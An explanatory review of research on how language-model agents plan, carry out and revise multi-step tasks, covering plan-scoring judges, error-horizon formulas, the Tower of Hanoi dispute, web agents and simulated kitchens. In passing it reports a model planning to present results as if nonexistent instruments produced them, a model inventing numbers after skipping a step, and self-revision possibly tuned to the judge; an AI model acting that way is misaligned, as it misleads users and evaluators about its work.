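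One user wanted to buy the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus enough extra cars to divide them equally. GPT-5's plan worked out how many extra cars were needed but priced only the ones in the picture, which the judge marked as faulty logic. GPT-5 broke constraints more often than it made logic errors. It broke a constraint in 16.4% of its whole plans, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o.

The judge had a reference answer but could accept answers that differed from it. On 54 correct answers that did differ, it agreed with human markers 92.6% of the time.

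The researchers compared whole plans with single next steps on the same 300 cases. On average, the 12 models got 42.3% of the whole plans right and 76.1% of the next steps, a gap of 33.9 percentage points. The gap was 5.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 53.0 for the small open model Qwen3VL-30B. These results fit the idea that a model can get the next step right without being able to plan the whole task in advance.

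GPT-5, one of the strongest models, however, wrote correct whole plans for 80.0% of the 300 cases but was right only 67.3% of the time when it had to predict three actions in a row. The difference probably comes from how much detail each test requires. In a whole plan, the model can describe a tool's input in words, such as "the list of video frames from an earlier step". When it predicts actions, it must supply the actual input, and the judge counts anything vague as an error. A whole plan can therefore be correct without containing the details an agent needs to carry it out.

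Other changes to the test affect the plan score but may not affect the result. With irrelevant tools added, GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Some of those plans would surely have failed, but the judge had to mark any use of an irrelevant tool as an error. In one case, GPT-5 planned to look up clownfish sightings in the right database, as it had when it passed without the extra tools. But it also planned to check species names with an irrelevant tool, and its score dropped from 1 to 0. The extra call might only have wasted a little time.

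Models can also write plans for tasks that no plan could complete. In 400 cases, the right answer was to refuse. When the task lacked information that only the user had, such as an email address from a phone call, GPT-5 refused 40% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 65% of the time. When the researchers removed a necessary tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the time. In one failed case, a model was asked to explain a joke with specialized instruments that did not exist. It planned to use general tools and present the result as if the instruments had produced it.

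### Revising plans and then executing them

None of these scores measures finished work, so the researchers also tested execution. They used 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for using tools, and 200 from τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service test τ-bench. Each of three models attempted every task in three ways. In direct execution, the model started work without a plan. In plan-first execution, it wrote a plan and carried it out. In the third, it revised the same plan once before carrying it out.

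For the revision, Gemini 3 Pro compared the plan with a hidden reference solution and returned a grade, the types of error and an explanation of what was wrong. It was told not to reveal any steps of the solution. The model that wrote the plan then revised it. The executor and settings were the same as in plan-first execution.

| Model | Test | Correct plans, before → after revision | Result: direct | Result: plan first | Result: revised plan | Average grade, before → after |
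|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ToolSandbox | 61.5% → 84.5% | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 0.66 → 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | τ²-bench | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | ToolSandbox | 75.5% → 88.0% | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 0.79 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | τ²-bench | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ToolSandbox | 81.5% → 92.0% | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 0.83 → 0.95 |
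| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ²-bench | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.86 |

The ToolSandbox results are percentages that measure how closely the agent's actions resembled the expected ones, not the share of tasks it finished. The τ²-bench results are the average reward per task, which is closer to a measure of end-to-end success.

In this experiment, the task, the model and the executor stayed the same while the plan changed, and performance went up in all six comparisons. This is good evidence that better plans can cause better results. A correlation between plan scores and success could not show this, because easy tasks might produce both good plans and good results, and improving a plan might then change nothing.

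The gain in reward is small next to the change in the plans. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by 40.5 percentage points and the reward by 0.07. In the formula that splits success by soundness, the gain from better plans depends on the difference between the success rates of sound and unsound plans. If a correct plan counts as sound and revision helps only by turning unsound plans into sound ones, that difference is 0.07 / 0.405, or about 17 percentage points. The same calculation gives 23 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Qwen3-VL-235B. All three differences are smaller than the invented agent's, which was 40 points.

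The table also shows that rejected plans often worked. GPT-4o's first plans on τ²-bench were correct for 35.0% of tasks, but its average reward was 0.56. If each task earns a reward of either 0 or 1, then at least 21% of all tasks succeeded after the judge had marked the plan as incorrect, which is about a third of the plans it rejected. The figures for the other two models are similar or slightly higher. Failures despite a correct plan were also common. After revision, 83.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans were correct but its average reward was 0.69, so this happened in at least 14.5% of tasks.

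Even a poor plan may be better than none. Qwen3-VL-235B's reward rose from 0.47 without a plan to 0.58 with one, although the judge accepted only 32.5% of those plans. Revising the plans added just 0.03 to the reward.

The experiment may exaggerate both effects. Gemini 3 Pro had the solution, and an explanation of what is wrong with a plan can reveal part of the answer even if it names no steps. Some of the gain in reward may therefore come from the solution, which a user with a new task would not have. Gemini 3 Pro is also the benchmark's judge, so the models rewrote their plans using feedback from the same model that scored them. With 200 tasks, chance alone could easily move any single reward by 0.03, so the consistent direction of the six results is more convincing than the size of any one.

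A separate experiment shows that the plan score is easy to change. The researchers asked six open models to criticize and rewrite their own whole plans. InternVL3.5-241B went from 22.0% correct to 28.7% with a general request to look for problems, and reached 51.3% with a list of the six error types. Because the models didn't execute the plans, the experiment can't show whether the list helped InternVL3.5-241B find real mistakes or taught it what the judge was looking for.

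But when the same model reconsidered single next steps with that list, its share of correct answers fell from 79.3% to 72.0%. In one such failure, a model had correctly planned to convert written predictions such as "5–15 years" into numbers before comparing them. When it reconsidered, it skipped the conversion to save time and made up the numbers.

### Choosing a model and choosing a plan

A plan score could help someone choose between models, if models that write better plans also finish more tasks. It could also help someone predict whether one model's plan for a particular task will work. A score can work well for the first purpose and be useless for the second.

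A correlation between plan score and success can come entirely from differences between models. Suppose one model writes high-scoring plans for 90% of its tasks and completes 80% of its tasks, while another writes high-scoring plans for 30% and completes 30%. Suppose also that, within each model, tasks with high-scoring plans succeed exactly as often as the rest. Combining equal numbers of results from the two models would still produce a correlation of about 0.31 between plan score and success.

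Few studies have tested the first question directly. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the ranking of 12 models by whole plans was very close to their ranking by next steps, with a rank correlation of 0.928. Both rankings use plan scores, so the correlation shows that planning ability is consistent across the two tests, but not whether better planners complete more tasks. Only three of the models also executed tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best whole-plan score among them on the main benchmark and the best results in both environments. Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-4o had similar planning scores, and which of them executed better depended on the environment and on whether they planned first. These results suggest that plan scores can separate models whose abilities differ clearly, but three models are too few to establish this.

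The household experiment gives weaker evidence that a better plan score means a better result. The same judge scored the plans of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, so their scores can be compared. The model with the higher plan score also finished more tasks in only one of the five ways of working, Search. However, the two models have similar success rates, and other causes of failure could easily mask the effect of a small difference in planning ability.

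The correlations from Oota and colleagues are the most direct evidence on whether a better plan score means a better result, and they are close to zero. The revision experiment suggests that they understate the benefit, since it implies that a correct plan raises the chance of success by between 10 and 23 percentage points. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of that size would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 if half the plans were correct, and less if nearly all of them scored well, as they did on ALFWorld.

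Aghzal and colleagues held the plan constant by giving web agents accurate human plans. Other researchers had experts score research ideas before and after people carried them out.

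## Carrying a known plan through many steps

An agent with a correct plan can still fail at any step. On a long task, even a rare mistake is likely to happen at least once. A judge who reads the plan sees the steps, but not how reliably the agent will carry them out.

### The horizon formula

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy. Assume that p is constant, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects one. A single wrong step then ruins the task, so the chance of completing t steps is p^t.

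The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

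The 50% horizon is the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no errors. When errors are rare, it is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), where p is the accuracy per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that models complete in human working time. Steady doubling of that length requires smaller and smaller gains in step accuracy.

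The formula also shows that a plan score leaves out the effect of plan length on execution. An agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 has an 82% chance of completing a correct 20-step plan and a 13% chance of completing a correct 200-step plan, though both plans could deserve full marks.

### A task with no planning in it

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The sequence of words was the plan, so the model never had to decide what to do next. For example, if "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, the model should answer 88, 57, −7 and −39 when given those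 words in that order.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run by turn 15. Under the formula, that implies a step accuracy of at most about 95.5%. Since its first turn was nearly perfect, its accuracy probably fell along the way.

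Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they did only half of the step, either looking up numbers or adding pairs of them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and it was lower still when they also had to look the number up. Models seem to have difficulty keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

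Sinha and colleagues also measured whether each new total was correct given the previous one, so a model that had made an earlier mistake could still get credit for adding the next number correctly. Accuracy fell over the course of the task even on this measure.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Adding errors lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because a language model tends to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another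 mistake.

Greater size made models nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but it did not stop them from getting worse as the researchers added errors to that history. This was true of models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.

Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning, or making more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, when their thinking mode was switched on. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to write out their reasoning, which may have directed them toward the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The system also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn less dependent on previous ones. Gemma3 models continued to self-condition even when instructed to think step by step.

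Other remedies had limits. Asking models to recheck their totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks soon filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting old turns improved accuracy but is safe only when the agent no longer needs the information in them.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside the laboratory task, by reading failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like it occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in the simulated shop WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants. These estimates are rough because whether a step in such a task is wrong is often a matter of opinion.

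### Longer runs and later models

The researchers then tested how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. According to the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about one in 1,900. Because a model could add a list in parallel instead of one number at a time, the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, and written reasoning again made a large difference.

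These figures are out of date because all four models now have successors. Tests of later models have used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable with these. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview could solve harder versions of nine kinds of puzzle than older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they too failed beyond some level of difficulty.

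In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested two newer models, Sol 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, at recovering a hidden logical formula one term at a time. Each prompt listed the terms found so far and 32 rows of data. To find the next term, the model had to work out how every known term affected the data and cancel those effects.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
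|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Finding a term takes some inference as well as calculation, so this isn't a pure test of execution. But a follow-up with two small Qwen3 models suggests that the calculation was the obstacle. After each model had solved one step by writing and running a program, the researchers stopped it from running code. The working program was still in its context, but both models did no better than chance on the next step, when they had to do the calculation by hand.

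An agent that can hand its steps to a program may therefore have a far longer horizon than the same model without one. This doesn't help with every task because, as Sinha and colleagues note, some reasoning is too fuzzy to write as a program.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about long tasks began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023.

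Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near the size where they failed, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, called it very unlikely that such models would lead to general intelligence, since AI had solved this puzzle in 1957. It also acknowledged that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

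Sinha and colleagues read the Hanoi failures as failures of execution. The models began with many correct moves, which suggests that they had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out. An experiment by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple supports this reading. If the models had lacked the plan, including the algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt should have improved their accuracy, but it did not. Shojaee and colleagues draw a different conclusion because they count following a procedure as part of reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. If execution means carrying out steps that are already decided, the models failed at execution, whatever else the result shows about reasoning.

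Poor execution does not explain the failures on all four puzzles, though. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, usually by about the fourth move. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, points out that each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. An early failure in River Crossing looks more like bad planning than bad execution.

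Lawsen also found a serious flaw in the original test. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to find one. They removed those cases but replied that models were already failing with three pairs, where a solution exists. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

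Another objection was that the models ran out of room or chose to stop. Lawsen cites outputs in which a model described the pattern and then declined to write out the rest. Goedecke also suggests that models give up on the ten-disk puzzle. In the round-up *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, an economist compares them to a person who has five minutes to do an hour's work and would settle for an approximate answer.

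Limits on output length can't be the whole explanation. By Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for the moves in small batches, so that no single reply had to be long, Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at about eight disks.

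Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they were right nearly every time, although there were few trials. The models had probably seen this textbook program in training, so the result is little evidence of whether they could have discovered the method. But it shows that they could state a correct plan for a puzzle whose 32,767 moves they could not have listed.

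The clearest evidence about execution came in November 2025. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, a total of 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. They gave the model the strategy, as the Apple team had done in its experiment with the algorithm, but they changed how it carried the strategy out:

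1. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.
2. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.
3. It sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, then passed the winning position to the next call.

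If each sample is right with probability p, errors are independent and the wrong samples all agree with one another, then a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Without the vote, the chance of a million correct steps in a row would be effectively zero.

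The error rate of single calls also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This suggests that a Hanoi move does not get harder because the puzzle is long, and that much of the difficulty of long puzzles comes from making the model work through a growing record of its own output. In related work, *LEAD* (2026) reports that separating the steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did. The million-step run was the success of a whole system in which people had already divided the task into equal steps, and few real plans can be divided so neatly.

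### Where the formula's assumptions fail

Step accuracy is rarely constant, but researchers have to score individual steps to show that it has changed, because even a constant error rate makes longer runs fail more often. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) did this for Qwen3-8B, run without reasoning over 400 steps. At each step the model numbered a record, copied its code, added two numbers and flagged any code it had seen before.

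Error rates changed differently for different parts of the step. Errors in spotting repeated codes rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 per 1,000 in the second, while errors in copying and adding stayed at around 4 or 5 per 1,000. The record number was correct in all 8,000 steps, but when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, it went wrong in all 20 runs. A single value of p can't describe such an agent, even on a task made of identical steps.

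In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's record numbers to be 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never corrected it. It added one correctly at each later step, but every answer was wrong because the starting number was wrong. With a reminder of the true number before each message, the model returned to the right count within two steps.

Errors can also cluster in particular places. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on computing MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The task took 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. At a step accuracy of 0.99, the formula predicts a 14% success rate. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%)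 were correct, which would imply a step accuracy of about 0.9975.

But another 71 runs on those servers never produced a code, some of them development runs that the researchers had stopped. Counting all 71 as failures gives a success rate of 20% and a step accuracy of about 0.992. The failures were also spread unevenly, in a pattern that independent errors would not produce. Nearly half of the 71 runs ended within the first 24 calls, and seven of the long runs skipped exactly the same eight rounds of the procedure.

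Success depended heavily on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' result, where the Qwen3 models did well after the system had deleted their earlier reasoning. The difference may be due to the tasks, since the last answer in Sinha and colleagues' task shows the running total, while the MD5 agent also has to remember its place in the procedure and which number goes where.

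If errors at different steps aren't independent, the horizon can be shorter or longer. Self-conditioning shortens it, because one error makes the next more likely. But if errors are concentrated in certain tasks, long runs succeed more often than the average step accuracy suggests. For example, if an agent's step accuracy is 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.9 on the other half, the average is 0.9495, and the formula gives a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps. The true figure is about 45%, because the agent completes most of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

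Clustered errors also limit how much voting can help. In the million-step run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. If a model's most common answer to a step is wrong, more votes only confirm the mistake. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) suggests that success at such games depends on whether the most likely answer is the right one.

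The remaining assumption is that every error is fatal. Some do no harm, such as the duplicate lookups that Pai and Xian saw in successful runs, and agents can notice and correct others. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, m the share of errors that would spoil the result, and c the share of those that the agent corrects in time. The chance of a fatal error is then e × m × (1 − c), and the horizon at 50% success is roughly

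H ≈ 0.69 / (e × m × (1 − c))

With an error rate of 1%, the basic formula gives 69 steps. If half the errors are harmless and the agent corrects half of the rest, the horizon rises to about 277 steps with no change in step accuracy. The values of m and c depend on the task as well as the agent. A wrong search wastes a few seconds, but an agent that pays with the wrong card may be unable to reverse the payment.

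## Turning steps into actions and changing a failing plan

Keeping a running total and moving a stack of disks are unusually easy plans to carry out, because each step specifies the action and nothing outside the model can go wrong. Most plans are vaguer. For example, "Filter the jobs by department" doesn't specify which button to press, and the button may not work. The agent has to find the concrete action that carries out the step, which researchers call grounding. It then has to notice when a step has failed and, if necessary, change the plan.

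### Accurate plans on live websites

In March 2026, Aghzal and colleagues measured planning, low-level execution and replanning separately on their 104 live web tasks. To make the human plans, they took tasks in which experts had marked the points a successful run must pass through, used GPT-5-nano to turn those points into written steps, and corrected the steps by hand. The agent worked on one step at a time, reading a text version of the page and choosing an action. A checker decided whether the agent had achieved each step. A judge then read the history of actions and the final page and decided whether the agent had finished the task.

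With these human plans, GPT-5-nano, the best of three models, completed every step of 38.5% of the plans and finished 36.4% of the tasks. If the plans were sound, 36.4% is a measured success rate given a sound plan, compared with the 50% assumed for the invented agent. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck.

| Model | Tasks finished with human plans | Actions that changed nothing | Direct jumps to links that did not exist | Steps in the model's own prose plans that matched a human step |
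|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 36.4% | 34.2% | 32.0% | 70.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.2% | about 25% | 25.3% | about 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 41.2% | 31.2% | 78.4% |

The last column, a kind of plan score, doesn't predict the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote shorter plans than GPT-5-nano, with fewer irrelevant steps, but when working from a good plan it finished fewer than half as many tasks. With 104 tasks, chance could explain the gap between GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, but probably not the one between GPT-5-nano and Gemini.

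About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page. In 10.4% of its failures, it had tried the same action more than three times. One action in six took place outside the task's website, as when an agent looked on Wikipedia for something it should have found on ESPN. Some actions worked but did the wrong thing. An agent that needed to filter by the safety department clicked a button labeled "Safety" and reached a page about the company's safety practices.

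How the model states its action also matters. When GPT-5-nano had to write out both the type of action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because the target didn't exist. When it chose from a numbered list of everything possible on the page, only 2% were invalid, but they could still be wrong, and the model tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure. With more kinds of action available, including web searches and direct jumps to an address, 3% were invalid. An agent that got stuck would often search or jump, which led it to links that didn't exist.

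One task was to find the deals at Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. GPT-5-nano planned to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals, which sounds reasonable. To select the park, the agent searched the web, clicked a result for a different park, Great Adventure, and then jumped to a page listing all the parks. It tried to choose Great Escape from a menu there and failed. It clicked the menu open and failed again, then did both once more with the same result and never reached the deals.

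A plan's level of detail affects how easily an agent can act on it. The models often split a human step into several smaller ones. In 68% of these cases for prose plans and 73% for PDDL plans, the smaller steps were workable when the original was not. But splitting a step that was already compact could make it harder to carry out. Some of what counts as poor execution here may therefore come from plans that were correct but too brief for this executor.

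All three models were small models from 2025, and GPT-5-nano was the checker and the judge as well as one of the agents. The researchers agreed with its final verdict in 43 of 50 cases. An error rate of 14% could noticeably raise or lower a success rate of 36.4%, and a model that judges itself may be lenient. Stronger models do better at computer use. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 computer-use test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those are end-to-end scores, so they can't show how much of the gain came from better plans, clicks or recovery.

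### Changing the plan after seeing the site

When a step kept failing, the agent in Aghzal and colleagues' experiment could write one new plan. By then it had explored the site, and it completed more steps and finished more tasks with the new plans. These plans were less similar to the human ones, so judging them by similarity would have made replanning look slightly harmful. The share of human steps matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for prose plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans.

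A human plan is based on assumptions about how the site works, so an agent that has found a menu broken has good reason to depart from it. Some of the change may also come from the prompt, because agents that kept their old plan were instructed to list only the remaining steps. Those shortened plans would lack some of the human steps, and the share of human steps missing from PDDL plans did rise from 2.2% to 14.5%.

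Better plans may not account for all of the improvement, because replanning also gave the agent a second try at the task. A fair comparison would give the original plan a second try too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning, so a second try wasn't enough by itself for every model.

### Constraints that come to light late

*AdaPlanBench* tests replanning when the agent always learns what was wrong with its last plan. It contains 307 household tasks. At the middle level of difficulty, each task has about 20 hidden facts about the home and 22 hidden user preferences. The agent learns about one of these constraints only when it proposes a plan that violates it. For instance, if it suggests ironing a suit to remove the wrinkles, it may learn that the house has no iron and that the user worries about tools that get very hot. It then has to suggest something else.

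Nobody carries out these plans, so the result still measures only the plans themselves. LLM judges check each plan for violations and rate it from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the tools would be available, whether they would physically work as described, whether the plan would achieve the goal, and whether it is safe. To pass, the final plan must have no violations and average at least 4 on each criterion. GPT-5 did best of the ten models, passing 67.75% of the tasks.

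Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a plan that violated no constraints in 91.2% of tasks but passed only 34.5%. Most of its permitted plans failed, usually because the judges doubted they would work. The model had dropped the methods the user ruled out without finding an effective replacement.

Forgetting explains only a little of this. When the prompt listed all the known constraints at every turn, the models produced more plans without violations, but three of the four models gained less than 3 percentage points in accuracy. Telling a model which of the judges' four criteria its plan had failed raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. But in fixing that fault, the models broke constraints that their earlier plans had met, and the share of plans without violations fell by about 20 percentage points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones.

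The models that passed most often also ran into more hidden constraints per turn, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the ten models for both kinds of constraint. This may be because a model that suggests very different ideas learns faster which ones are ruled out, though with only ten models the link could have some other cause.

### Tools that break

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores finished tasks rather than written plans, despite its name. An agent has to answer 327 questions about a shop's records with a collection of 1,665 tools. It can't see the whole collection, so it searches by describing what it has or needs, and gets up to 30 tools at a time. Every question needs at least five different tools, because one tool's output is another's input. To look up a refund, for example, an agent might first need an order number from another tool.

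This test included stronger models than the web experiment, and they rarely made invalid tool calls. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.7% of calls were invalid, and it answered 77.1% of the questions correctly. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 6.3% and 51.9%. For the small GPT-5.4-Mini, they were 51.7% and 3.1%. Invalid calls can ruin a weak model's work, but they can't explain why GPT-5.4 failed on nearly half the questions.

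Liu and colleagues looked for where failed runs went wrong. They counted a tool call as progress if it produced a new piece of information that at least one route to the answer required. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made a useless call and never progressed again. Before 78.0% of the useless calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. It tended to use tools from its latest searches, but the useful one had often come from an earlier search.

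A related problem occurs in long programming sessions, where the system summarizes the record of the work once it no longer fits in the model's context. According to OpenAI, each summary can leave out why a fix failed. An agent without that detail may try the same fix again. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes in Codex that carry over from one context to the next.

In the shop test, the agent got back on course before failing in only 3.0% of the failed runs. This figure excludes runs in which the agent recovered and succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that they rarely do.

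The researchers also broke some of the tools, always leaving at least one route to the answer. A broken tool behaved in one of three ways:

- It returned an error message, such as "endpoint unavailable".
- It returned a useless value as if nothing were wrong, so that a request for the status of a refund might return "tuna".
- It did a similar but different job, such as giving the status of the order instead of the refund.

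GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. For every model tested this way, useless values did more harm than error messages or similar tools, apparently because the agents didn't realize that the tool had failed and passed the value on to the next tool. A refund status of "tuna" should be easy to recognize as an error. A real fault is more likely to return a plausible value, such as "refunded" for an order that nobody has refunded, which would be much harder to detect.

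Telling agents to keep exploring helped little. Whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to continue, up to five times per question. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, even though the message revealed that the answer was wrong, which a user with a real question often wouldn't know.

### Failures that raise no alarm

An agent needs a signal that something has gone wrong before it can replan. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, June 2026) tested plans for cooking, where an agent can spoil the result without any step failing. In its main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks it, then cuts vegetables for a salad on the same unwashed board. The salad is unsafe to eat even though every action succeeded.

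They call this a latent failure, as opposed to an immediate failure, which stops an action from happening. Some latent failures are reversible. For example, a cook who forgets to salt a soup can add salt later. Others are irreversible, such as leaving the baking powder out of a cake, which can still be baked but will come out flat.

To detect such failures, the researchers built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Like the VAL program for block plans, the simulator checks each action's preconditions. It also tracks changes that the preconditions don't cover, such as contamination spreading from raw meat to a board and then to the next food placed on it. When the plan ends, the simulator checks for remaining problems, such as contaminated food on a plate or a stove left on.

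Six models wrote plans for 100 dishes, which took about 27 actions on average. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of plans without any failure, at 17%. For GPT-5.4, 13% of plans had no failure and 56% had a latent failure. For Claude Opus 4.6, 29% of plans had a latent failure, and nearly all of those had an irreversible one.

These scores are low partly because the simulated kitchen has strict rules. The cook can hold only one thing at a time, so a plan fails if it has the cook pick up an egg while holding a bowl, which a person could do easily. The cook must also wash dirty eggshells before cracking them, which many people never do. The contaminated board is a better test of the plans, because a person who followed the written steps exactly would make the same mistake.

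Comparing different ways of working with the same model gives the most useful result. The first two columns of numbers in the table are averages per plan.

| How GPT-5.4 worked | Immediate failures | Latent failures | Plans with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Acted one step at a time and saw each result | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Wrote the plan, then revised it using a checklist | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
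| Predicted the effects of each action before writing it down | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

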